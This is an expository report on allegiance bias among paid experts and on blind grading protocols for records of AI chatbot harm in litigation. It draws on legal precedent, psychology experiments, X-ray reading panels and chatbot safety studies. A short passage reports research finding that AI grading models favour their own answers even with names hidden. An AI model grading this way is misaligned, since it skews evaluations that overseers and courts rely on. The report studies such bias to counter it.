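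English judges have a more direct remedy for selection. When a side has obtained a report from one expert and wants permission to use another, the judge can require it to disclose the first report. The Court of Appeal approved this condition in *Beck v Ministry of Defence* (2003), and in *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011) it applied the condition to a report the claimant had obtained before suing. A law firm that replaced a lenient evaluator with a severe one might therefore have to disclose both reports. But the judges in *Edwards-Tubb* treated private advice differently if a side obtained it before the formal steps leading up to a lawsuit. A firm that consulted its five evaluators early enough could probably still keep four of them secret.

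## Which safeguards reduce the bias?

Safeguards that rely on experts thinking harder have a poor record. In experiments, telling opposing experts to consider both sides did not narrow the gap between them, nor did having them testify together. Withholding the payer's identity is more promising, because experts can then favour the payer only by guessing who it is. But nobody appears to have measured how much this reduces allegiance bias. The studies usually cited for it measured how much jurors trust a blinded expert, or how closely blinded readers agree.

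### Instructions to consider the other side

Courts sometimes ask psychologists whether a child's account of sexual abuse is credible, and researchers have used that task to test remedies for allegiance bias. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions* (Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which students played the expert, with 143, 139 and 123 participants. The students read a file about a father suspected of abusing his daughter, along with a letter from the defence or the prosecution that stressed the evidence for its side. In all three experiments, students with the defence's letter found the accusation less reliable than those with the prosecution's letter did. In the second experiment, the researchers told some students to look for points on both sides, and in the third they also described three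 possible explanations for the accusation, but neither instruction removed the bias.

The students received the three explanations after reading the file, when they may already have made up their minds. In *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, Arbiyah, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) therefore described two scenarios to students before they read the file. In one the abuse had happened, and in the other somebody had led the girl to believe it had. The scenarios made no difference to 150 students who received no letter. A second experiment gave 205 students a letter from the prosecution, a letter from the defence or no letter, but this time the letters had no effect. With no allegiance bias to reduce, the experiment could not test whether the scenarios reduce it. The students worked online, which may have weakened the letters' influence, and 47%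 of participants dropped out.

When the researchers pooled both experiments, students who had considered the scenarios rated the father's guilt at 41 out of 100, compared with 45 for the others. The paper reports an effect size of 0.127, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.25. The guilt rating was the only one of seven measures on which the groups differed, and the difference suggests more caution about guilt in general rather than less loyalty to the side that hired the expert.

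Otzipka and Volbert tested a more demanding method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richard Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. The expert fills in a matrix with the evidence in rows and the possible explanations in columns. In this experiment the explanations were that the child was describing real abuse, was lying, or was repeating what others had suggested. The expert marks each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or neutral for each explanation and deletes any row with the same mark throughout. The expert should then prefer the explanation contradicted by the fewest pieces of evidence, even if another has more support.

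Each of the 159 participants learned that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. About half used the matrix. The rest followed the usual German method, which also requires experts to consider alternative explanations, but less formally. Everyone rated the accusation's credibility from 0 to 100 and named the evidence that had influenced them most. The researchers scored that evidence from −1, if all of it helped the defence, to +1, if all of it helped the alleged victim's side.

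| Hired by | Credibility, usual method | Credibility, matrix | Evidence score, usual method | Evidence score, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The experiment is not good evidence that participants' credibility ratings were free of bias. With both methods combined, the defence's experts gave an average rating of about 20 and the alleged victim's about 27. The hiring party made a statistically significant difference to the evidence participants stressed but not to their ratings, though both results were close to the usual 5% cut-off. If the hiring party had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large 4.7% of the time for the evidence scores and 6.0% of the time for the ratings.

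The matrix had no significant effect on either measure. The gap in evidence scores between the two sides was a little wider with the matrix (0.23) than without it (0.14), though chance could easily explain the difference. The expert still decides which marks to enter, so a matrix can organise a biased reading of the evidence without correcting it.

These results provide little evidence about experienced court experts, because more than half the participants were students and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They settled for an 80% chance because too few volunteers knew the field well enough. Each of the six groups had only 23 to 31 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the matrix.

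Some exercises have reduced related biases. Arbiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rassin gave people a murder case with two possible suspects. Mentioning the second suspect made no difference, but people who wrote out how each police finding fitted that suspect rated the evidence against the first as weaker. The business students in Babcock and colleagues' damages experiment listed the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap between the two sides shrank by almost four-fifths. Nobody appears to have tried that exercise on expert witnesses. An AI harm evaluator working for a family could try it by writing down, before grading each borderline reply, the best argument that the reply was harmless.

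### Opposing experts in the same room

Some courts in Australia and Canada have opposing experts testify together, according to Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence*. Lawyers call this concurrent testimony or "hot tubbing". An expert might be more moderate if a colleague can object on the spot.

In *Testing the Waters*, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students to judge whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. They sorted participants into prosecution and defence experts by their existing attitudes, then randomly assigned them to testify jointly, separately or as the court's own expert. Before testifying, the joint pairs wrote a report on where they agreed and disagreed.

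Prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence experts did, with an effect size of 1.87, and the gap persisted under joint testimony. Ratings from experts who testified jointly differed by only 0.04 standard deviations from those of experts who testified separately. Participants' attitudes determined which side they were on, so the 1.87 reflects both this selection and later drift toward their side. Joint testimony could hardly undo the selection. The comparison between joint and separate testimony is also imprecise, because only 48 of the 93 participants who reviewed the evidence stayed until the testimony, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.04 difference extends to 0.71. Joint testimony may still help a judge see where two experts disagree, even if neither changes their opinion.

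### Experts who see bias only in others

A remedy that depends on experts' effort also requires them to believe they need it. *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, a survey of 80 forensic mental health professionals, found that evaluators see less bias in themselves than in their colleagues, which matches earlier surveys. Evaluators also tend to believe they can correct bias through introspection, although research has found it ineffective.

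*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes six mistaken beliefs about bias identified by the neuroscientist Itiel Dror. Experts may believe that bias affects only unethical people, that it affects only incompetent people, or that their expertise protects them. They may also trust technology to remove it, see it only in their colleagues, or think they can overcome it by willpower. Trusting technology is an obvious risk for evaluators who have a language model grade the conversations but write its instructions themselves. DiCiro and Sreenivasan conclude that self-awareness is not enough and that experts need outside procedures. They also cite a recent review of the field that found many studies of bias but few that described an effective remedy.

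### Hiring an expert who does not know the side

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed putting an intermediary between the lawyer and the expert. The procedure has four steps:

1. A lawyer for either side tells the intermediary what qualifications the expert needs and supplies the case file.
2. The intermediary chooses an expert who is willing to testify for either side, for example at random from a screened list.
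3. The expert writes an opinion without knowing which side requested it.
4. The lawyer reads the opinion and decides whether to use it.

Choosing the expert at random removes most of the lawyer's opportunity to pick a favorable one, and hiding the client's identity should keep the expert from drifting toward the client's side while forming an opinion. The expert could still drift once they start preparing for trial with the lawyer, but the other side could compare any new position with the written opinion.

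The lawyer can still discard an unfavourable opinion and hire an ordinary expert. In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), Robertson defends this option as necessary to get lawyers to use a voluntary procedure. A lawyer who uses a blind opinion in court must disclose every other blind opinion obtained on the same question. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide for lawyers adapted from Robertson's research, allows only one attempt, and the intermediary swears that it consulted only one expert.

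The one-attempt rule preserves the value of a blind opinion that reaches the jury. In the earlier example of a law firm that privately consulted five evaluators, a finding of danger should have left jurors only 60% sure that the chatbot was dangerous, rather than 80%. A blind evaluator's finding of danger should leave them 80% sure, even though they would never have heard the opposite finding. But the rule does not help when the firm discards the blind opinion. If the chatbot is safe and evaluators wrongly find danger 20% of the time, the blind opinion will go against the firm 80% of the time. The jury may then hear from an evaluator the firm chose for being severe, without learning that a blind evaluator found no danger.

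Jonah Gelbach, another law professor, has considered making each side disclose how many experts it consulted, or allowing only the first expert's opinion. Robertson objects that a good lawyer can often predict an expert's opinion from earlier cases and so needs to consult only one. Robertson cites research on birth-injury lawsuits, in which only 21% of the doctors who often testified divided their work almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. A lawyer could choose a doctor who usually testifies for the lawyer's side and truthfully report having consulted only one expert.

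Lawyers may not want to give up choosing their own experts. Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality* objects that Robertson's plan would take the selection and control of experts away from the parties completely, and that not every expert can read studies as critically as a lawsuit demands. The first objection overstates the plan, since either side can decline to use it. The second is a reason to screen experts carefully, especially in AI evaluation, where it isn't yet clear which qualifications to require.

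### More persuasive, but more accurate?

In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial in which two medical experts testified. The video randomly presented one expert, or neither, as blind. When neither was blind, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blind expert for either side seemed more credible and roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that side. Starting from 46%, doubling the odds of a negligence finding would raise the share to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%. A blind expert also changed the simulated damages by more than $100,000.

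The effect was less consistent in later work. In *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, blind experts again seemed more credible to mock juries deliberating about a civil case. In a criminal case, a blind expert helped only the defence.

These experiments measured how persuasive staged testimony was, so they cannot show whether blinding would have changed a real expert's opinion or made it more accurate. The word "blind" could mislead a jury into trusting an opinion more than it deserves if the expert had guessed who was paying or had seen only one side's documents.

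The argument that blinding prevents drift is strong but mostly indirect. In the 2013 experiment, experts' scores differed according to which side they believed had hired them, so withholding that information should remove the difference. A direct test would compare the findings of hired and blind experts given the same file, but no such experiment on allegiance bias appears to exist. The closest comparison is the court's experts in Otzipka and Volbert's study, whose evidence scores fell between those of the two sides but did not differ significantly from either. However, these experts knew who their client was and received a letter that set out both sides' arguments.

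### Releasing the file in stages

Forensic laboratories have developed a related safeguard called linear sequential unmasking, in which an analyst examines the evidence and records a result before seeing information that might suggest the answer. For example, a DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. In an expanded version for other kinds of expert work, experts start with the most objective material, see other people's conclusions later, and never see irrelevant information.

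Dror's experiments with fingerprint examiners show why the order in which experts receive information might matter. According to DiCiro and Sreenivasan, examiners were more likely to match two prints if they had heard that a witness placed the suspect at the scene. Robertson notes that the same examiner has reached different conclusions about the same task when the accompanying information changed. These experiments measured how context affects an expert's consistency, not whether staged release reduces allegiance bias. An expert who receives a file in stages may still know who is paying.

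Staged release can be combined with hiding particular opinions from evaluators. California's state hospitals, for instance, hide the prison system's opinion from evaluators who assess whether some offenders with mental disorders need compulsory treatment after prison. This lets the evaluators reach their own view before learning what another agency wants or expects.

The method works best when evidence and context are easy to separate. A civil case may involve decades of medical records in no clear order, and questions of causation often depend on details that look irrelevant at first, so removing too much can make an opinion less accurate. For example, a chatbot's reply to "I'm going away tonight" may seem harmless unless the grader knows that the user mentioned suicide ten messages earlier. The grader therefore needs the earlier messages, but does not need to know the law firm's name.

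### Panels of blinded X-ray readers

For decades, researchers have used blinded panels to read workers' chest X-rays. Lawson, LeMasters and colleagues (2001), in *Reliability and Validity of Chest Radiograph Surveillance Programs*, studied 652 people who had worked with refractory ceramic fibre, a heat-resistant material. Three B readers, doctors certified to grade chest X-rays, graded the films without knowing the workers' identities, their medical or job histories, or each other's grades. About a quarter of the films came from people with no known exposure to the fibre. A change in the lining of the lungs counted only if at least two of the three readers reported it.

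The readers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 when they saw one view of the chest and 0.59 with three. Earlier studies had reported kappas from 0.06 to 0.83. On the single views, one blinded reader reported changes in 16 people and another in 46. Blinding therefore does not remove the advantage of selection, because a lawyer who knew the readers' habits could still gain by choosing the second one, even if that reader never learned who was paying.

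The two-out-of-three rule limits the influence of an unusually severe reader. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of wrongly marking a healthy film positive, at least two of the three will do so about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If one positive reading out of three is enough, as it could be when N&M sent silica films to further doctors, a healthy film will be counted as positive 49% of the time. The rule helps less if the readers tend to make the same mistakes.

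Lawson and colleagues also compared the first readings with follow-up films taken over about 12 years. Of the people who first tested positive on three views, 74% were also rated positive in the follow-up, compared with 48% for a single view. But the same three readers graded the later films, so this shows that their findings persisted, not that they were correct. The study had no unblinded readings for comparison, so it cannot show what blinding added. An industry group paid for most of the study, so it is at least one example of industry funding a blinded test.

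*Public Health Implications of the Variability in the Interpretation of 'B' Readings* (Parker, Bender and colleagues, 1989) reported a much wider gap between a first reader and a blinded panel. The first reader found changes in the lining of the lungs on 30% of 566 films from Minnesota, while at least two of three blinded readers found them on 4%. These readings came from a public health inquiry, so a wide gap can arise without a lawsuit. But blinding may not have caused the lower rate, because the panel members were also different people and at least two of them had to agree.

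Blinding the readers doesn't make the rest of a study neutral either. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reports that Otha Linton, who helped run the Johns Hopkins study of asbestos X-rays, said a group of lawyers, mostly for defendants, had funded it. Its lead researcher, Joseph Gitlin, had earlier been a consultant to lawyers defending asbestos companies. A spokesman for the plaintiffs' lawyers' association dismissed the study as giving its funders the result they wanted. He also cited testimony from the general counsel of a trust that pays asbestos claims, who said the trust's own back-up readers disagreed with one another more than half the time. Robertson and Yokum put the word "independent" in quotation marks when describing the study's outside readers. Even if those readers knew nothing about the funding, the study's design could reveal only errors made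 by the plaintiffs' side.

### When the expert guesses who is paying

A lawyer who requests a blind opinion still supplies the file, and the file may reveal the client. If it contains only the most disturbing conversations a teenager had with a chatbot, an evaluator will probably guess that the family's lawyers sent it. An intermediary could reduce the risk by obtaining the complete logs. It could also ask both sides to agree on the file, but the lawyer would then have to give up secrecy.

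Suppose 60% of blind evaluators guess the payer correctly, 20% guess wrongly and 20% have no idea. If a guess affects judgment as much as knowing the answer, the wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones:

remaining drift = (share guessing correctly − share guessing wrongly) × original drift

Here 40% of the drift would remain, so a 3-point gap like the one in the 2013 experiment would shrink to 1.2 points. Researchers could estimate the shares by asking each evaluator, once they have submitted their grades, to guess who was paying.

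A small gap between the two sides could also be misleading. If every blind evaluator assumes that a family's lawyers are paying, the grades from those the developer hired may shift in the same direction as the others'. The gap would disappear, but all of them would report too much harm. Detecting that error requires conversations whose correct grades are already known, like the pre-graded films recommended in the silica hearings.

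## How could blind scoring be applied to records of AI failures?

Graders can judge a chatbot's replies without knowing who is paying and, with some effort, without knowing which product generated them. At least two research teams have had clinicians grade simulated mental health conversations without telling them which chatbot was replying, though not for a lawsuit. Blinding protects the grades from bias, but not the choice of which harm to test and which prompts to use, and that choice can change a failure rate as much as biased grading can.

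### A protocol in eight steps

No standards body appears to have adopted a protocol for grading AI failures blind. These eight steps are this report's own proposal, based on the evidence on X-ray panels, expert witnesses and chatbot tests. They require an intermediary that neither side controls.

1. Before testing, the evaluator registers the definition of harm, the prompts, the number of runs, the model version and settings, and the grading rule.
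2. Different people write the prompts, run the conversations and grade them.
3. The person running the conversations logs every one, including those that go well.
4. The intermediary removes the payer, product and version from the transcripts and numbers them at random.
5. The intermediary mixes in control conversations, some from other chatbots and some with known correct grades.
6. Two or more graders score every conversation independently.
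7. The intermediary reveals which product produced each conversation only when all the grades are final.
8. The evaluator reports every run.

Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar to the first and last steps for independent verification organisations. Each organisation would record its plan before testing, justify any later change, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. An evaluator could then follow up a surprising reply without presenting it as something the test was designed to find.

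A law firm may not want its opponents to see the plan in advance. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a "commit-reveal" procedure for scores on AI benchmarks, which could also keep a test plan secret. The evaluator would put the plan through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. After the test, the evaluator would disclose the plan, and anyone could put it through the same function to check that it hadn't changed, since changing even one prompt would produce a different string. A firm could still register ten plans and disclose only the one that gave the best result, so the registry would also have to record how many plans each client had registered.

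Separating prompt writers from graders matters because someone who wrote a prompt to provoke a failure knows what to look for in the reply. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians graded conversations between chatbots and simulated users. One clinician had helped write the users' profiles, so the researchers left out that person's ratings of how realistic and how suicidal the users seemed.

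The order of the transcripts matters too. Bentley and colleagues gave each clinician 10 to 20 conversations from the same chatbot at a time. The clinicians did not know its name, but they could have become used to its style. Shuffling conversations from several chatbots makes it harder to get used to any one style.

The intermediary, rather than the lawyer, should choose the graders. Attfield and Petsonk write that research panels reading chest X-rays should exclude readers at either extreme. The intermediary could give candidates the same practice conversations to grade and leave out the most severe and most lenient graders.

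### Grading the 200 conversations blind

In the earlier example of 200 chatbot conversations, the family's evaluator graded 40 as harmful and the developer's graded 10, because they disagreed about the 30 borderline ones. Suppose an intermediary now adds 200 controls. Of these, 100 come from other companion chatbots that received the same prompts. A panel of clinicians has unanimously judged another 80 harmless and the last 20 harmful. Two blind graders score all 400 in random order and give these verdicts on the original 200:

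| | Grader B: harmful | Grader B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: harmful | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Grader A: harmless | 8 | 168 | 176 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The graders agree on 186 conversations, or 93%. Grader A calls 12% harmful and grader B 13%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.12 × 0.13 + 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.781

and

kappa = (0.930 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.68

The two sides' evaluators had a kappa of only 0.35 on the same conversations. This excludes the controls, because those with known answers are easy to score and would raise the kappa.

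Both blind graders call 18 of the 200 conversations (9%) harmful, and at least one of them calls 32 (16%) harmful. If a third blind grader settles the 14 disputed conversations and finds six of them harmful, the blind failure rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%.

The family's evaluator, who knew which side was paying, reported 20%. The 8-point difference could come from being hired by the family, or the evaluator may just be strict in general. To help distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could also grade the 100 control conversations, knowing that they come from other chatbots and not the product in the lawsuit.

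| Conversations | Blind failure rate | Rate from the family's evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in the lawsuit | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Other chatbots | 7% | 9% | 2 points |

Strictness should affect an evaluator's ratings of every chatbot, while the payer's interest should affect only ratings of the product in the lawsuit. If the two sets contain similar shares of borderline conversations, strictness explains about 2 of the 8 points. The other 6 points, or 12 conversations, suggest a bias against this product. That bias may not be drift, since the law firm may have chosen an evaluator who already disliked the company.

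The known answers show how often the graders raise false alarms. If the graders mark none of the 80 harmless controls as harmful, their false-alarm rate on such conversations is probably below 4%, so false alarms of that kind can't explain most of the 12%. With only 20 harmless controls, the same result would leave room for a rate as high as about 14%, so the whole 12% could be false alarms.

Control conversations with known answers test graders only on easy cases, because an answer counts as known only if experts agree on it. Experts have no agreed answer for harder cases, such as a reply that warmly tells a lonely girl the chatbot would notice if she disappeared.

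### How far blind graders agree

Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians grade each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot recognised a risk of suicide. Agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters. But the most common disagreement between two clinicians was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm", although the scale had a category in between.

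*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested blind grading on simulated conversations with teenagers and found lower agreement, at 0.55. Three clinicians graded each of 30 conversations without knowing which chatbot or simulator was used or what grades the others gave. They had to decide both which of 22 safety criteria applied and whether the chatbot met them. They also found it hard to agree on how far a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager had not mentioned.

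*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their ratings also differed consistently, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that they had different ideas of good care, with one putting safety first and another putting more weight on keeping the user engaged.

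The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues may have agreed better because they were trained on a form with 30 specific items. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared its habits. If graders in a lawsuit about suicide disagreed as widely as the psychiatrists did, the failure rate could depend largely on who was chosen to grade. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, so an evaluator should report each grader's failure rate as well as the combined one.

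### When the writing gives the product away

Deleting a chatbot's name does not disguise its style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to identify which developer's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for no more than 35% of those from eight other developers. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, so the figures for chat replies may differ. A companion chatbot's assigned personality may also disguise the underlying model. Human graders may be worse than AI models at identifying the developer, but someone who has read hundreds of ChatGPT conversations could probably recognise another.

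The intermediary could have a model rewrite every reply in a uniform style, but that might alter what the graders are supposed to judge. For example, a reply may encourage a teenager's dependence through its warmth. Choosing controls that resemble the product, including some from the same developer's other models, would be safer. At the end, the intermediary should ask the graders to guess both the product and the payer.

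An AI grader may also favour its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions. With the names hidden, the models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09 places. Names had a larger effect in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who wrote the text. Hiding names is therefore worthwhile, but it does not stop models from favouring their own writing.

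An evaluator should not use a grading model from the developer being sued. A lawsuit usually concerns one developer, which leaves more graders to choose from than a broad comparison of chatbots does. In one such comparison, Mock and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5.5 as their grader because it matched the clinicians' majority slightly better than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but both models were among the 18 chatbots under test. Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling the verdicts of several models and never relying on a model to grade itself.

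### Models that change or disappear

A finding applies to the model version that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A failure record should do the same. But the version name in the log may be wrong, because a service can change or replace a model without changing its name.

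*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a cheap way to check which model a service is running. A tester asks the model for one-word answers to everyday requests, such as "Name a poet", and compares the answers with profiles of how often known models give each one. With 94 candidate models, 40 answers identified the right one 92.5% of the time. When Parikh checked 96 services offering open models, 92 appeared to be running the model they advertised. One of the other four was supplying Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

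An evaluator could ask the 40 questions before and after a test to see whether the model had changed. The method is less reliable for a companion app, since hidden instructions to the model lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. It also can't identify a withdrawn model unless somebody profiled it while it was available.

After a developer withdraws a model, the developer may be the only party that can still run it. A neutral operator could run the registered prompts on the developer's computers. If the developer refuses, the evaluator may have to report insufficient evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would make that an official finding so that companies could not improve their results by withholding access. In a lawsuit, however, that finding could help a developer that withholds access, because the family has to prove its case and missing evidence usually makes that harder.

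### Conversations that happened only once

Graders can score an injured user's saved conversations blind if an intermediary mixes them with other conversations. They need the saved records because nobody can rerun the conversations. If an evaluator sent the same messages again, the chatbot might answer differently, and the user would then have written something else.

Simulated conversations may be poor controls for real ones. Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5, and some remarked that the users repeated themselves. A grader might easily pick out the one real teenager. Conversations from other real users would be better controls, if those users consent or a court orders the developer to supply the records. Even then, graders may recognise a case that has been in the news. Blind grades can show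 that the replies were dangerous, but not that they caused the injury.

Confidentiality makes blind scoring harder to check. Mock and colleagues used simulated scenarios and transcripts but still withheld the full versions, because some included requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. Jafari and colleagues published their data, which contained no real users' messages. For sensitive material, Kalkar and colleagues suggest "data vaults", where evaluators can work with records but face limits on copying them. The public would receive a statement of the test's scope, result and limitations. In a lawsuit, the opposing expert would also need the full record to challenge the grades.

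The requirement to report every run doesn't cover a consulting expert's private tests, so a law firm could wait to start the official protocol until a private trial looked promising. Evaluators could reduce this risk by refusing to work for a firm that won't disclose its earlier tests of the product.

### What blinding cannot fix

Mock and colleagues show how much the result can depend on decisions made before grading. They ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots and graded them all by the same criteria. In about half, they added instructions telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and to put safety first. The failure rate was 43.3% without these instructions and 24.9% with them.

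The choice of which harm to test mattered even more. With the instructions in place, chatbots failed 15% of the time on emotional dependence and 52% of the time on recognising indirect signs of suicide risk. A developer could commission a blind test of emotional dependence, a family's lawyers could commission one of recognising suicide risk, and both tests could follow the protocol perfectly.

The simulated user's behaviour also affected the result. Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued it once with the teenager accepting the limit and once with the teenager pushing back. Without the added instructions, pushing back raised the failure rate on diagnosing mental health conditions by 11.8 percentage points. An evaluator who simulated only teenagers who push back would therefore find more failures.

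Letting each side write half the prompts would show how much the failure rate depends on who wrote them. If the chatbot fails on 18% of the family's prompts and 6% of the developer's, the combined rate is 12%, but the report should give all three figures. The court would still have to decide which side's prompts better represent the use at issue.

Kalkar and colleagues also point out that an evaluator may correctly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion. Two graders could agree perfectly that a chatbot encourages dependence in simulated conversations, but their agreement would not show that real teenagers become dependent on it. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science, where "scientific foundation reviews" examine the evidence that a technique works and under what conditions. They would require evaluators to say so when no reliable method exists for answering the question they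 were asked.

### Hidden tests of the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues also want AI evaluators to take proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories. The tests would be hidden among an evaluator's routine jobs where possible, because people may take more care when they know somebody is checking. An accredited body would run them under ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for providers of such tests.

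The testing body could also use a hidden test to check for allegiance bias. It could pose as a plaintiff's law firm and send an evaluator 100 conversations, then pose as a developer several months later and send 100 others of matched difficulty. Half the evaluators would receive the jobs in the opposite order. If evaluators consistently found more harm when working for the law firm, the difference would be drift toward the side that hired them. Evaluators would have to agree in advance to occasional undercover tests, for example as a condition of certification.

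### A precedent in fair-housing tests

Federal rules already restrict the financial interests of some people who are paid to look for wrongdoing. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gives money to private nonprofit groups that send testers to pose as renters or buyers and find out whether landlords discriminate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Housing Initiatives Program* (1995), in the text current in June 2026, requires testers in this programme to have training or experience. The testers, the groups that run the tests, and those groups' employees may not:

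- have an economic interest in the outcome of the test;
- be a relative of any party in the case;
- have worked for or had another affiliation with the person or organisation under test within the past year;
- be a licensed competitor of that person or organisation.

A similar rule for AI harm evaluators would allow a law firm to pay for a test but not to offer a share of the settlement. It would also exclude people who had recently worked for the developer or who worked for a rival. Unlike the housing rule, it would need to cover ties to whoever pays for the test. An evaluator who had worked for the same law firm for ten years could meet all four of the housing rule's conditions.

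The housing rule also leaves incentives in place for the groups. Its ban on an economic interest does not take away anyone's right to recover damages for an injury. To qualify for some of the funding, a group must have experience enforcing "meritorious claims", which the regulation defines by results such as lawsuits and settlements that bring money or other relief. The group therefore benefits from a record of successful claims, even though an individual tester may earn the same whatever the landlord does.

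HUD's *Expanding the Fair Housing Testing Pool for FHIP and FHAP Funded Entities* (2024) dropped a ban on testers with certain criminal convictions but kept the ban on testers with an economic interest. It dropped the first ban partly because testers often record their visits, and the recordings often matter more than the testers' word. Similarly, a saved transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, so that point depends less on the AI harm evaluator's honesty. The evaluator must still judge whether the reply was harmful, so the grading needs its own protection against bias.

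### An experiment on AI harm evaluators

Researchers could measure allegiance bias in AI harm evaluators by adapting the 2013 experiment on forensic psychologists. They would recruit people who test chatbots or review conversations and have everyone grade a first set of transcripts before hearing about any client. Then they would randomly split the evaluators into three equal groups and tell one that a plaintiff was paying, another that a developer was, and the third that a court was. All three groups would receive the same fee, grading rule and second set of transcripts, which would include many borderline conversations. Afterwards the researchers would explain the deception to the evaluators.

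The main measure would be the difference between the plaintiff and developer groups in how many borderline conversations they called harmful. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of evaluators needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For a medium effect, *d* = 0.5, this gives 63 evaluators per group, and a more exact calculation gives 64. Three groups would need 192 evaluators. Paying each of them the $400 that the 2013 participants earned would cost about $77,000. If evaluators' counts of harmful replies among 30 borderline conversations had a standard deviation of 6, an effect of 0.5 would be a difference of three conversations.

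The first set of grades would provide the missing estimate of evaluators' leanings before they are hired. Researchers could also use it to adjust for each person's usual severity, so the experiment would need fewer evaluators. If the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.7, about 33 evaluators per group would be enough (64 × (1 − 0.7²)).

The researchers should also ask for a short written report and have blind raters score which side it favours, because a count of harmful replies could miss the kind of bias McAuliff and Arter found in experts' planned testimony.

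A court group would help to show which side's grades had shifted, which the 2013 experiment could not do, but 64 people per group may be too few. If plaintiffs' evaluators grade 0.25 standard deviations higher than the court's evaluators, and developers' evaluators grade 0.25 lower, the two sides differ by 0.5 but each differs from the court group by only 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.25 would take about 250 evaluators per group, or about 130 with an adjustment for their earlier grades. A fourth group that was told nothing about the client would test whether blinding brings evaluators' grades closer to those of the court group.
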